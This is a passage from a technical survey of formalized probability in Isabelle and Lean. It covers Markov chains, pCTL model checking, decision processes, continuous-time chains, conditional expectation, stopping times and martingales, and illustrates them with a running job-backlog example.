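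Under the same conditions, the expected time to enter the set is finite. For the held backlog, solving the corresponding equations gives an expected time of about 20,900 steps from level 3. The operator of this system can sensibly ask for a bound over a fixed number of steps, or for the fraction of time the level spends at 10 or above.

### Checking pCTL formulas

Probabilistic computation tree logic (pCTL) is a language for statements of this sort. Each formula is true or false at each state. In the stopped variant, for example, "the probability of eventually reaching 10 is at most 0.003" is true at levels 0 to 3 and false at level 4, where the probability is about 0.0060. Formulas can be nested, so a user can also ask for the probability of reaching a state where this formula fails.

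A model checker takes a finite chain and a formula and computes the set of states where the formula is true, starting with the innermost subformulas. To find the probability of reaching a set, it first searches the transition graph for states where the probability is 0 or 1, then solves linear equations for the rest. In the stopped backlog, 10 is unreachable from 0, so the checker sets h(0) = 0, which the equations alone do not determine. Hölzl and Nipkow verified pCTL model checking in Isabelle, and the theory is part of the Markov_Models entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

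### Two protocols of arbitrary size

A model checker such as PRISM analyses one finite chain with specific numerical values, whereas *Interactive verification of Markov chains* proves formulas for two network protocols that hold at every size.

In ZeroConf, a device joining a local network chooses one of 65,024 addresses at random and asks whether anyone is using it. If no reply arrives in time, it asks again, and after N + 1 unanswered requests it keeps the address. Let *q* be the probability that the address is taken, and *p* the probability that a request or its reply gets lost. If the address is taken, all N + 1 requests go unanswered with probability pᴺ⁺¹; otherwise the device learns of the conflict and starts again. The probability *P* of ending up with a duplicate address therefore satisfies

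P = q (pᴺ⁺¹ + (1 − pᴺ⁺¹) P), so P = q pᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − q (1 − pᴺ⁺¹)).

The Isabelle proof uses induction on the number of remaining requests. For 16 hosts, three requests and *p* = 0.01, the paper gives a bound of 10⁻¹³, which is wrong. The general formula is correct and gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Exchanging the values of *p* and *q* gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, so the error may come from swapping them when entering the numbers.

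The paper also bounds the expected cost of an allocation, measured in time. With 2 milliseconds per request and a one-hour penalty for a duplicate address, the expected cost is at most 0.007 seconds, nearly all of it from waiting for the three requests. The whole development took a couple of days and is about 260 lines long.

Crowds hides which user is contacting a server. The user's computer passes the request to a random participant, who forwards it to another random participant with probability p_f and otherwise contacts the server. The paper proves that the participant who contacts the server is independent of the user who started the route, so the server learns nothing about the user from its contact.

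Some participants may collaborate to identify the sender. If *H* of the *J* participants are honest, the route includes a collaborator with probability

(1 − H/J) / (1 − p_f H/J).

If a message's path includes a collaborator, the participant just before the first collaborator is the original sender with probability 1 − p_f (H − 1)/J, where H of the J participants are honest and p_f is the probability of forwarding. With 20 participants, three of them collaborators, and p_f = 0.75, the probability that a path includes a collaborator is about 0.41, and the probability that the participant before the first collaborator is the sender is 0.40. To keep the second probability at or below one half, p_f must be at least J/(2(H − 1)), which is 0.625 here. This is possible only if more than half of the participants are honest.

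The paper then shows that the collaborators learn on average at most (1 − p_f (H − 1)/J) log₂ H bits about the sender. In the example, that is about 1.6 bits, while identifying one of 17 equally likely senders takes about 4.1. The Crowds formalization took one person a couple of weeks and about 1,060 lines. Both analyses describe the protocol as seen by an outside observer. For Crowds, the paper does not derive the chain from the behaviour of the individual computers, which would need a separate proof.

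### Recurrence and invariant distributions

An invariant distribution π satisfies π(y) = Σₓ π(x) K(x)(y) for every state *y*. For the held backlog, we can find it by detailed balance, which requires the probability flow from each state to another to equal the flow back:

0.3 π(k) = 0.7 π(k + 1).

Detailed balance implies invariance, because the sum over *x* of the flows into *y* equals the sum of the flows out of *y*, which is π(y). Each level is therefore 3/7 as likely as the one below, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

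π(k) = (4/7)(3/7)ᵏ.

The distribution π is geometric, and it gives level 10 or above a probability of (3/7)¹⁰, or about 0.00021. When the rise probability is 1/3, π(k) = (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹, and Hölzl reports that the Isabelle proof of invariance is almost automatic.

Hölzl proves that a chain's distribution converges to an invariant distribution if one exists, every state can be reached from every other, and the chain is aperiodic. A chain that alternates between two states has an invariant distribution but is not aperiodic. Once started in either state, its probability of being in the first state switches between 0 and 1 forever. The held backlog meets all three conditions, and it is aperiodic because it can stay at 0 for a step. The probability that it is at level 10 or above after *n* steps therefore tends to 0.00021, whatever the starting level.

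The proof runs two independent copies of the chain, one from a fixed state and one from the invariant distribution. The product of the two chains is again a Markov chain, and Hölzl shows that it satisfies the same conditions. The copies therefore almost surely meet, and their future distributions agree from then on.

Hölzl also connects the invariant distribution to return times. A state is recurrent if the chain almost surely returns to it, and positive recurrent if the expected time to return is finite. If all states can reach each other, either all are positive recurrent or none are, and an invariant distribution π exists only if all are. The expected time to return to state k is then 1/π(k). The held backlog returns to 0 after 1.75 steps on average, and to 10 after about 8,370. If the rise probability were 0.5, detailed balance would make all levels equally likely, which is impossible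 for infinitely many levels. The chain would still return to 0 almost surely, but the expected return time would be infinite.

For a finite chain, an invariant distribution is an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue 1 and non-negative entries that sum to 1. Thiemann uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns such eigenvectors of non-negative matrices, to prove that every finite chain has an invariant distribution, and that it is unique if every state can reach every other. Uniqueness can fail without this condition. If the stopped backlog also stops at 10, then staying at 0 forever and staying at 10 forever are both invariant distributions, as is every mixture of the two.

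These results concern the probability of being at a given level at a late step, not the fraction of time that a single run spends there. Finding the limit of that fraction requires an ergodic theorem.

### Decision processes and schedulers

In a Markov decision process, someone chooses an action at each step, and the action determines the distribution of the next state. Suppose the machine that serves the backlog also has an economy mode, in which the level rises with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.6. Hölzl models this as a function that maps each state to a set of distributions, here one for each mode. A scheduler is a rule for choosing among them, and it may depend on the whole history. Fixing a scheduler gives a Markov chain with its own trace space, so the safety question must be answered for the worst scheduler.

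For finite processes, Hölzl proves that the maximum probability of reaching a set is again the least solution of a set of equations, which now take the maximum over the actions. A scheduler that looks only at the current state attains this probability. In the stopped backlog, the worst scheduler always uses the economy mode, and the probability of reaching level 10 from level 3 rises from 0.00245 to about 0.042.

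Hölzl also verifies a program that checks bounds computed by other software. To certify an upper bound *u* on the maximum probability, the program checks that *u* is 1 on the target and 0 where the process has already failed to reach it. At every other state, it checks that the average of *u* after one step is at most its current value, whichever action the scheduler takes. For lower bounds the inequality is reversed, but this is not enough, because a state that loops forever could be given the bound 1 although the process never reaches the target from there. The certificate must therefore also include, for each state with a positive bound and each action, a possible next state that is fewer steps from the target. Checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions, and the certificate need not contain the optimal scheduler.

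Many applications maximize reward instead of the chance of reaching a target. If the process never ends, the usual approach is to multiply the reward at step *n* by λⁿ for a discount factor λ below 1, which keeps the total finite. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the best achievable value *v* is the only bounded solution of the Bellman equation

v(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + λ Σₜ K(s, a)(t) v(t) )

when each state has finitely many actions. They built their own model, because Hölzl's does not let a scheduler choose actions at random. They define the value of a strategy as a limit of expected total rewards on the trace space, which they construct with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Two earlier formalizations, including Chevallier and Fleuriot's, define it directly as a sum of the expected rewards at each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the two definitions agree.

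Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for *v* and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ. To find a strategy within ε of the best, it can stop once two successive guesses differ by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), which is about 0.0013 for λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verify this method, policy iteration and two faster variants, and generate executable programs from them. One variant, Gauss–Seidel value iteration, uses each state's new value immediately when updating the states that follow. The standard textbook proof assumes without argument that some strategy attains the maximum the method needs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz supply that argument and change the algorithm's last step so that they can prove its answer is within ε of the best.

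The tests covered 47 planning problems, with a four-hour limit on each. Verified value iteration with exact fractions solved only 24, because the fractions grow longer with every round. With floating-point numbers it solved 41, against 35 for PRISM, but rounding errors void the guarantee. The best compromise was for a fast unverified program to find an approximate answer, which a verified solver with exact arithmetic then used as its starting point. This solved up to 40 problems and kept the guarantee. The whole development has about 13,000 lines.

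### Markov chains in Lean

Mathlib defines Markov kernels, the trajectory measure and invariant measures. A Lean user can therefore state that (4/7)(3/7)ᵏ is invariant for the held backlog and prove it by checking one equation per level. Formal proofs of convergence to the invariant distribution are harder to find, and convergence is one of the theorems that Coelho's finance library takes as hypotheses.

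A Lean package by Shangtong Zhang, written for the analysis of learning algorithms, covers finite chains. It uses Doeblin minorization, which requires a number of steps *m*, a probability ε > 0 and a distribution ν such that, from every state, the distribution after *m* steps is at least ε times ν. We can then think of the chain as drawing its state from ν with probability ε every *m* steps, regardless of its current state. If two copies of the chain start in different states, the distance between their distributions is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − ε every *m* steps. It follows that the chain has a unique invariant distribution and converges to it at a geometric rate, which is called geometric mixing.

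In Degenne's weather example, the next day is good with probability at least 0.4 and bad with probability at least 0.2, whatever today's weather. The condition therefore holds with *m* = 1, ε = 0.6 and ν = (2/3, 1/3), so each day distances shrink to at most 0.4 times their previous value. Starting from a good day, the probability of a good day is 0.8, then 0.72, then 0.688, and its distance from the limit 2/3 shrinks to exactly 0.4 times its previous value each day.

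The held backlog does not satisfy the condition. After *m* steps the level has moved by at most *m*, so two copies that start far enough apart cannot reach a common level, and no ε works for all starting levels. The condition does hold for a queue that has room for only 10 jobs and loses any that arrive when it is full. From any level, ten falls in a row leave the queue empty, so we can take *m* = 10 and ε = 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. This guarantees that the distribution is within 0.01 of the invariant one after 1,610 steps. The chain actually converges much faster, but this bound takes only one line of arithmetic.

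A Lean project on Hopfield networks (neural networks that store patterns) includes a proof of the Perron–Frobenius theorem. As in Isabelle, the theorem yields a unique invariant distribution for a finite chain in which every state can reach every other. Unlike the Doeblin argument, the theorem does not by itself give a rate of convergence.

### Continuous time

Suppose jobs arrive at a machine at random moments, rather than at fixed time steps, at a rate of 3 per hour, and the machine finishes them at a rate of 7 per hour while it has work. A continuous-time Markov chain is specified by such rates, one for each ordered pair of distinct states. The time until a transition with rate *r* would occur, if no other transition happened first, has an exponential distribution, so it exceeds *t* with probability e⁻ʳᵗ.

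The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Continuous_Time_Markov_Chain* uses a jump-and-hold construction. The chain stays in each state for an exponentially distributed time whose rate, the escape rate, is the sum of the rates out of that state. It then jumps to a next state with probability proportional to the transition's rate. In a queue with 3 arrivals and 7 departures per hour, the escape rate is 10 per hour when at least one job is waiting, so the level changes after 6 minutes on average and goes up with probability 0.3. At level 0 only an arrival is possible, so the chain moves to level 1 after 20 minutes on average.

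Another natural model has a separate clock for each possible transition, and the system makes the transition whose clock rings first. The theory proves that the two models are the same. In the example, the time until the first of the two clocks rings is exponential with rate 10, and that clock is the arrival clock with probability 0.3, independently of the waiting time.

The time of the latest jump and the new state together form a discrete-time Markov process, so the construction needs no new theorem about measures on uncountably many times. The states of this process include a real number, so Hölzl needed Markov kernels and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem here instead of the discrete distributions of the earlier theory. The state at time *t* is the one the chain entered at its last jump up to *t*.

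There may be no such last jump. Suppose a chain starts from 0 and moves from state *n* to *n* + 1 at rate 2ⁿ. Its expected holding times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which sum to 2, so the chain almost surely makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. The limit of the jump times is called the explosion time, and the chain has no state after it. Isabelle's function for the state at time *t* then returns an arbitrary value, about which nothing useful can be proved.

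The theory proves that the explosion time is almost surely infinite if the escape rates are bounded. Multiplying each holding time by the escape rate of its state gives independent exponential times with rate 1, whose sum is almost surely infinite. If no escape rate exceeds *c* (10 for the backlog), the sum of the actual holding times is at least 1/*c* times this sum, so it is infinite too.

The transition probability p(x, y, t) is the probability that a chain started in *x* is in *y* at time *t*. To avoid the arbitrary value, the Isabelle definition counts only paths whose state at time *t* can be read off after finitely many jumps. If a chain can explode, its transition probabilities may therefore sum to less than 1. The theory proves that p(x, y, t + u) is the sum over *z* of p(x, z, t) p(z, y, u), so that the chain can be restarted at any fixed time. It also proves the backward equation,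 which for the backlog at level 3 reads

d/dt p(3, y, t) = 3 p(4, y, t) + 7 p(2, y, t) − 10 p(3, y, t).

Hölzl does not prove that this equation has only one solution, but expects the case of finitely many states to follow easily from existing Isabelle work on differential equations. Without a proof of uniqueness, a user who solves the equation numerically cannot conclude in Isabelle that the result is the transition probability.

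The theory also requires every escape rate to be positive, which rules out a state that the chain never leaves, so the stopped variant does not fit as it stands. One fix is to replace level 0 with two copies, both treated as empty, that the chain alternates between at rate 1. The chance of reaching 10 before the queue empties is still 0.00245, because it depends only on the order of the jumps, not their timing.

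In continuous time, detailed balance for the running queue is 3 π(k) = 7 π(k + 1), which gives the same distribution as the held variant in discrete time. The two agree because the held variant is the queue observed at random moments that come at a rate of 10 per hour, including moments when the machine is idle and nothing changes. The states at successive jumps have a different invariant distribution, since the queue always leaves 0 at its next jump, whereas the held variant stays there with probability 0.7.

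In Lean, packages on Markov semigroups and the Hille–Yosida theorem approach continuous time through the transition probabilities. A Markov semigroup is a family of transition kernels, one for each length of time, in which moving for time *t* and then for time *u* is the same as moving for time *t* + *u*. The Hille–Yosida theorem characterizes the operators that generate such families. When the backlog is at a level *k* above 0, the generator sends a function *f* to 3(f(k + 1) − f(k)) + 7(f(k − 1) − f(k)). A semigroup gives the distribution at any fixed time, but a statement that the level never reaches 10 concerns the whole path, so it also requires a measure on paths. For a queue with known rates, the jump-and-hold construction is the shorter way to get this measure in Lean, since Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem already applies to states that pair a real time with a level.

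## Representing what is known at each time

A scheduler that switches the backlog's machine between modes may use past and current backlog levels but not future ones. To state this restriction in a theorem, we need a formal way to represent the information available at each step. Probability theory uses a sigma-algebra for this. For example, the sigma-algebra for an observer who has seen only the first of two steps contains four events.

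### Conditional expectation

Let *f* be an integrable quantity, meaning that its absolute value has a finite average, and let *G* be a sigma-algebra of events that the observer can recognise. A conditional expectation of *f* given *G* is an integrable function *g* with two properties:

- *g* is measurable with respect to *G*, so the observer can work out its value;
- for every event *A* in *G*, the integral of *g* over *A* equals the integral of *f* over *A*.

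Suppose *f* is the backlog's level after two steps and *G* is the information from the first step. By the first property, *g* has one value after a rise and one after a fall, and the second property determines both values. The integral of *f* over the event "the first step was a rise" is 0.09 × 5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.08. This event has probability 0.3, so *g* is 1.08 / 0.3 = 3.6 after a rise. The integral over "the first step was a fall" is 0.21 × 3 + 0.49 × 1 = 1.12, so *g* is 1.12 / 0.7 = 1.6 after a fall. Both values are 0.4 below the level after the first step, because a step changes the level by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

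Two conditional expectations *g* and *g′* of *f* given *G* agree almost surely. The event *g* > *g′* is in *G*, and the integral of *g* − *g′* over it is 0, so the event has probability 0. The same holds for *g* < *g′*. Since the definition determines *g* only up to events of probability 0, most equations about conditional expectations hold only almost surely.

On a probability space, every integrable function has a conditional expectation. *On the Formalization of Martingales* (Keskin, 2023) gives a counterexample for infinite measures. If the sigma-algebra *G* contains only the empty set and the whole space, a conditional expectation given *G* must be constant, and the only integrable constant on a space of infinite measure is 0, so an integrable function with a non-zero integral has no conditional expectation given *G*. The theorems therefore require the measure to be sigma-finite on *G*,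 meaning that countably many events in *G*, each of finite measure, cover the space.

Later proofs mostly use a few rules. By the tower property, conditioning on more information and then on less gives the same result as conditioning only on less. In the example, 0.3 × 3.6 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 2.2, the plain average of the level after two steps. A factor the observer already knows can move outside the conditional expectation. Conditioning on information independent of *f* leaves the average of *f* unchanged.

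### How Mathlib and Isabelle construct it

Ying and Degenne construct the conditional expectation for functions with values in any Banach space, a normed vector space in which every Cauchy sequence converges. Examples include the real numbers and ℝⁿ, whose vectors can list the levels of several queues.

The construction starts in L², the space of functions whose square is integrable. The functions in L² that are measurable with respect to *G* form a closed subspace, and the conditional expectation of *f* is its orthogonal projection *g* onto that subspace. The difference *f* − *g* is orthogonal to every function in the subspace, including the one that is 1 on an event *A* in *G* and 0 elsewhere. The integral of *f* − *g* over *A* is therefore 0, which is the second property.

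This covers the indicator function of any event of finite measure. Ying and Degenne then extend the operation to an indicator times a fixed vector, to finite sums of these, and to limits of such sums, which include every integrable function. Mathlib already used a special case of this extension to define the integral. Ying and Degenne generalized it, so the same code now produces both the integral and the conditional expectation.

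Lean accepts the conditional expectation `μ[f | G]` for any *f* and *G*. Its value is 0 if *f* is not integrable, if *G* contains sets that are not events, or if the measure is not sigma-finite on *G*. If *f* is integrable and measurable with respect to *G*, the value is exactly *f*.

Sébastien Gouëzel had already formalized conditional expectation in Isabelle for real-valued functions, and Keskin extended it to Banach spaces. Keskin defines a predicate `has_cond_exp M F f g`, which holds when *g* is a conditional expectation of *f*. The function `cond_exp M F f` is defined as some such *g*, or 0 if there is none.

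To prove existence for a function with finitely many values, Keskin multiplies the real-valued conditional expectation of each indicator by the corresponding vector and adds up the results. For a general *f*, the proof takes functions sₙ with finitely many values that converge to *f* and have norm at most twice that of *f*. Conditioning never increases the average distance between two functions, so the conditional expectations of the sₙ form a Cauchy sequence in L¹. A subsequence converges almost surely, and its limit has both properties. Keskin did not use the L² route because Isabelle had the projection theorem only for complex vector spaces.

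The constructions have little effect on users, but the definitions matter in three ways.

- If *f* is already known, Lean users can replace `μ[f | G]` by *f* everywhere, while Isabelle users get an equation that holds almost surely and must carry that qualification through the proof.
- Isabelle's integral, and therefore Keskin's operator, requires a Banach space with a countable base. Lean accepts any Banach space, but asks for strongly measurable functions, which are limits of functions with finitely many values. For real-valued functions, this is the same as being measurable.
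- In both libraries, the default value 0 spares users from proving integrability just to write an expression, but it can also hide a mistake. Suppose a repair costs 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, so that its mean is infinite. For an observer who knows the exact cost, a more general textbook definition gives that cost as the conditional expectation, while both libraries give 0.

### Conditional distributions

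The conditional probability of an event *B* given *G* is the conditional expectation of its indicator, which is determined only up to a set of probability 0. There can be uncountably many events, and the union of their exceptional sets need not have probability 0. There may therefore be no outcome at which the separately chosen values form a probability distribution. A **regular conditional distribution** avoids this problem because it is a single Markov kernel, which gives a probability distribution at every outcome.

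The **disintegration theorem** provides such kernels. It splits the joint distribution ρ of a pair (Y, Z) into the distribution ρ_Y of *Y* and a kernel η from values of *Y* to distributions of *Z*:

ρ(B × C) = ∫_B η(y)(C) ρ_Y(dy).

Let *Y* be the backlog's level after two steps and *Z* its level after one. The backlog is at level 3 after two steps with probability 0.42, of which 0.21 comes through level 4 and 0.21 through level 2, so η(3) gives each of those two levels probability 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. Someone who sees only that the backlog is back at 3 should consider both routes equally likely. Degenne uses this kind of reversal to define the Bayesian posterior distribution in Mathlib.

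Division works here because *Y* has finitely many values. If *Y* is a real number, each value may have probability 0, and the theorem needs *Z* to take values in a **standard Borel space**. This is a space whose sigma-algebra is generated by the open sets of some Polish topology, and it is measurably equivalent to a subset of the real line. A distribution on the line is determined by the probabilities it gives to the intervals (−∞, q] with *q* rational. There are countably many of these intervals, so their exceptional sets together have probability 0, and outside those sets the probabilities define a distribution. This argument does not work in a general measurable space, where the theorem can fail.

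Mathlib's theorem also allows the joint distribution to depend on a parameter *x*, and η must then be measurable in *x* and *y* together. To ensure this, the theorem assumes that either *x* takes only countably many values or countably many sets generate the sigma-algebra on the values of *Y*. The proof takes finer and finer finite partitions of the values of *Y*, computes a ratio on each cell as in the backlog example, and obtains η from a martingale convergence theorem.

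A user who has built a chain from its kernel doesn't need disintegration to predict the next state, since the kernel already gives that state's conditional distribution. For such cases Mathlib has a predicate, `IsCondKernel`, which holds when a given kernel disintegrates a given joint distribution. It applies on any measurable space.

### One definition of independence

Two random variables *X* and *Y* are independent if, for all measurable sets *A* and *B*, the probability that *X* lies in *A* and *Y* in *B* is the product of the separate probabilities. They are conditionally independent given *G* if the same equation holds almost surely for probabilities conditional on *G*. A library that defined the two notions separately would need two proofs of most lemmas.

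Degenne's definition covers both ordinary and conditional independence. It takes a kernel κ from some space *T* to the outcomes and a measure μ on *T*, and requires the product rule to hold under the distribution κ(t) for μ-almost every *t*. This is ordinary independence if *T* has a single point, and conditional independence if κ is the regular conditional distribution given *G*. Mathlib proves each lemma once for kernels and derives the two special cases in one line each. It treats sub-Gaussian random variables, which are used in concentration bounds, the same way.

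The disadvantage of defining conditional independence through kernels, as Mathlib does, is that the outcomes must form a standard Borel space, which the textbook definition does not require. Degenne accepts this because applications almost always have a conditional kernel anyway. In return, Lean's type checking catches many mistakes, because kernels between differently typed spaces compose only if the types match. Proofs about conditional expectations, by contrast, involve several sigma-algebras on one space, which are easy to confuse.

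The backlog's trajectories form a standard Borel space, so the definition applies to them. The levels after one and three steps are not independent, because the probability that they are 4 and 6 is 0.3³ = 0.027, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.3 × 0.027 = 0.0081. But they are conditionally independent given the level after two steps. If that level is 3, for example, the first step was a rise with probability 0.5, the third is a rise with probability 0.3, and both are rises with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

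### Filtrations and processes

A **filtration** assigns a sigma-algebra Fₜ to each time *t*, and Fₛ is contained in Fₜ whenever *s* ≤ *t*. In the natural filtration of a process, Fₜ contains exactly the information gained by watching the process up to time *t*. For the backlog, Fₙ contains the events determined by the levels up to step *n*.

In Lean, a filtration is a structure that combines the family of sigma-algebras with proofs that it grows and that each member contains only events. The time index can be any type with a preorder. Isabelle uses locales, which are named contexts with fixed objects and assumptions. Keskin's locale also fixes a starting time t₀ and assumes nothing about earlier times. A process indexed by the non-negative reals can therefore use Isabelle's ordinary type of real numbers.

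A process *X* is **adapted** if the observer knows its present value at every time. In Lean the condition is `∀ i, StronglyMeasurable[ℱ i] (X i)`, which means that for every time *i*, the value of *X* at *i* is measurable with respect to the information at *i*.

In discrete time, a process is **predictable** if the observer knows each of its values one step ahead. The backlog's level is adapted but not predictable. The machine's mode during step *n* + 1 is predictable because the scheduler chooses it based on the levels up to step *n*.

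In continuous time there is no next step, so the definition uses the **predictable sigma-algebra** on pairs of a time and an outcome. It is generated by sets that concern only the starting time and by the products (s, t] × *A* with *A* in Fₛ. Each product describes a rule such as "if *A* has happened by time *s*, use economy mode after *s* and until *t*". A process is predictable if it is measurable with respect to this sigma-algebra. Keskin proves that this agrees with the one-step definition in discrete time. *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, the plan of a collaborative project, defines the predictable sigma-algebra for any linearly ordered time index.

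Adaptedness is too weak in continuous time because it constrains each time separately. For example, let Xₜ be 1 if *t* is in the Vitali set, which has no well-defined length, and 0 otherwise. Each Xₜ is a constant, so the process is adapted to every filtration. But if a time *T* is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the event "X is 1 at time *T*" has no probability, because that probability would have to be the length of the Vitali set. A **progressively measurable** process avoids this problem. For every *t*, the value Xₛ, as a function of both the time *s* ≤ *t* and the outcome, must be measurable with respect to the Borel sets of times and Fₜ.

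The lecture notes *Continuous time stochastic processes* point out that, in discrete time, the value of a process *X* at a random time *T* is a countable sum of the terms "the value at *n* if *T* = *n*", so it is always measurable. Keskin proves that predictable processes are progressive, that progressive processes are adapted, and that in discrete time every adapted process is progressive.

| Notion | In discrete time | In continuous time | Lean | Isabelle |
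|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | value at *n* known at *n* | value at *t* known at *t* | `StronglyAdapted` | `adapted_process` |
| Progressive | same as adapted | path up to *t* jointly measurable at *t* | `ProgMeasurable` | `progressive_process` |
| Predictable | value at *n* + 1 known at *n* | measurable for the predictable sigma-algebra | defined in the Brownian motion project | `predictable_process` |
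| Stopping time | arrival at *n* known at *n* | arrival by *t* known at *t* | `IsStoppingTime` | `stopping_time` |

### Stopping times

A random time τ is a **stopping time** if, for every *t*, the event τ ≤ *t* is in Fₜ. In Lean this is

`∀ i, MeasurableSet[f i] {ω | τ ω ≤ i}`

or in words: at every time *i*, the information available decides whether τ has arrived yet. The Isabelle version, from Hölzl, in *Stopping Time*, is `∀t. Measurable.pred (F t) (λx. T x ≤ t)`, which has the same meaning.

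The first time the backlog reaches 10 is a stopping time, since it has happened by step *n* exactly when one of the levels up to step *n* is 10. The last time the backlog is above 5 is not a stopping time. Suppose the stopped variant begins 3, 4, 5, 6, 5. If the level never returns to 6, the last time above 5 was step 3, but it returns to 6 before emptying with probability about 0.425. The event "the last time was at most 4" therefore has conditional probability about 0.575 given the first four steps. If those steps decided the event, this probability would be 0 or 1.

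With probability about 0.9975, the stopped backlog never reaches 10, so the first time it reaches 10 is usually infinite. In 2023, Mathlib's stopping times had to be ordinary times, not infinity. Ying and Degenne therefore defined hitting times with a deadline, which became the value if the process had not reached the target by then. Setting the value to 0 when the process never reaches the target would not work, because the observer would have to know at step 0 that the backlog will never reach 10.

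Stopping times in Mathlib now take values in `WithTop ι`, the time index with infinity added. Mathlib's *Stopping times, stopped processes and stopped values* gives the time of the first head in endless coin flips as an example of a stopping time that may be infinite. The safety event of the backlog example is now τ < ∞. However, users must convert τ back to an ordinary time to write the value of *X* at τ, and this value is arbitrary if τ is infinite. In Isabelle, the time type itself must include infinity, so a filtration on it also needs a sigma-algebra at time infinity. Hölzl's version for ordinary natural numbers requires a proof that the awaited event happens in every outcome.

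The **stopped sigma-algebra** F_τ represents what the observer knows at time τ. It consists of the sets of outcomes *A* for which "*A* happens and τ ≤ t" is in Fₜ for every *t*. If τ is the first time the backlog reaches 10, then "the backlog fell to 2 before reaching 10" is in F_τ, but "the backlog falls to 2 afterwards" is not. This condition doesn't restrict *A* on outcomes where τ is infinite, so Mathlib also requires *A* to be an event.

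### Right-continuity and completeness

The definition of a stopping time works for any ordered time index, but some facts about stopping times depend on the index. According to the lecture notes *Martingales in discrete time*, it is enough in discrete time to check that the event τ = n is in Fₙ for every *n*, since τ ≤ n is a finite union of such events. In continuous time the union is uncountable. Uncountable unions are also an obstacle for hitting times, which Mathlib's *Hitting times* proves to be stopping times only in discrete time.

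Suppose a fluid level moves continuously, and let *T* be the infimum of the times when it is above 10. If the level first reaches 10 at time *t*, an observer at that time cannot tell whether it will rise above 10 immediately, in which case *T* = *t*, or turn back. Telling these apart requires information from slightly after *t*. Let Fₜ₊ be the intersection of all Fₛ with *s* > *t*. A filtration is **right-continuous** if Fₜ = Fₜ₊ for every *t*, and *T* is then a stopping time. More generally, when the filtration is right-continuous, a random time *T* is a stopping time if the event *T* < *t* is in Fₜ for every *t*.

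Marion (2025), in *Right-continuous filtration*, proposed a Lean definition of Fₜ₊ as the intersection of Fₛ over all s > t, except that Fₜ₊ = Fₜ when no later times are arbitrarily close to t. This exception makes every filtration in discrete time right-continuous. Otherwise, Fₙ₊ would be Fₙ₊₁, which includes information from the next step.

A filtration is **complete** if F₀ contains every subset of an event of probability 0. Changing an adapted process on such a set then leaves it adapted, which matters when a construction produces continuous paths only almost surely. Right-continuity and completeness together are called the "usual conditions", and authors often assume them throughout (Almost Sure, *Filtrations and Adapted Processes*, 2009).

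Completing a filtration can make a random time a stopping time. The held backlog almost surely returns above 5 infinitely often, so the last time it is above 5 is almost surely infinite. This time is not a stopping time for the natural filtration, because after any finite history the backlog could in principle stay at 5 or below forever. It is a stopping time for the completed filtration, because the event that it is at most *n* has probability 0 and so is in F₀.

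Stopping times also let a proof restart a process at a random moment. Degenne and colleagues prove that Brownian motion after any fixed time is a new Brownian motion, independent of the past. They leave the version for stopping times, which uses the stopped sigma-algebra, to future work.

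## Proving convergence and bounding maxima with Doob's theorems

Joseph Doob developed most of martingale theory in the 1940s. His theorems start from a condition on how a process changes on average between one time and a later one, given what the observer knows, and give conclusions about its whole history, such as a bound on the highest value it ever reaches.

### Martingales in the libraries

An adapted process *f* is a **martingale** for a filtration *F* if, for all times *i* ≤ *j*, the conditional expectation of f_j given F_i equals f_i almost surely. It is a **supermartingale** if the conditional expectation is at most f_i, and a **submartingale** if it is at least f_i. Mathlib's *Martingales* defines all three for a general time index, so the same definitions cover discrete and real-valued times.

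The level of the stopped backlog is a supermartingale, because it falls by 0.4 on average each step while it is above 0 and stays at 0 once it gets there. In the stopped variant, (7/3)^level is a martingale, since 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1. In the held variant it is only a submartingale, because from level 0 its value rises from 1 to 1.4 on average.

Every f_i must also be integrable in all three definitions. Mathlib's conditional expectation of a non-integrable function is 0, so without this requirement an adapted process whose f_i are all non-negative and non-integrable would count as a supermartingale. Ying and Degenne omit the requirement from their definition of a martingale, where it follows from the rest. If f_j were not integrable, the case *i* = *j* would make f_j equal to 0 almost surely and therefore integrable, a contradiction.

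### Optional stopping

According to Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)*, an adapted integrable process *f* in discrete time is a submartingale if and only if E[f_τ] ≤ E[f_π] for all bounded stopping times τ ≤ π. A stopping time is bounded if its value is at most some fixed number in every outcome. Applying the theorem to −*f* gives the reverse inequality for supermartingales, and a martingale satisfies E[f_τ] = E[f_0] for every bounded stopping time τ.

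The proof writes the difference f_π − f_τ as a sum of single steps, including the step from *i* to *i* + 1 only if τ ≤ *i* < π. Whether this condition holds is known at time *i*, so the event is in F_i and the average change of a submartingale over it is at least 0. For the converse, let *A* be any event in F_i, let τ be *i* on *A* and *i* + 1 elsewhere, and let π be *i* + 1. The inequality E[f_τ] ≤ E[f_π] then means that the integral of f_i over *A* is at most that of f_{i+1}, which is the submartingale property for one step.

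In *The Fair Games Theorem*, Paulson (2026) proves both directions in Isabelle. Claude 4.6 translated the proof from Mathlib, and Paulson polished it by hand.

The doubling strategy shows why the theorem needs a condition on the stopping time. A gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss and stops after the first win. The winnings are a martingale that starts at 0. The first win almost surely comes, after two rounds on average, and the gambler is then ahead by 1. With a deadline of ten rounds, the theorem applies. The gambler wins 1 with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1023 with probability 1/1024, so the mean is 0. A later deadline makes the loss rarer but larger, and the mean stays at 0.

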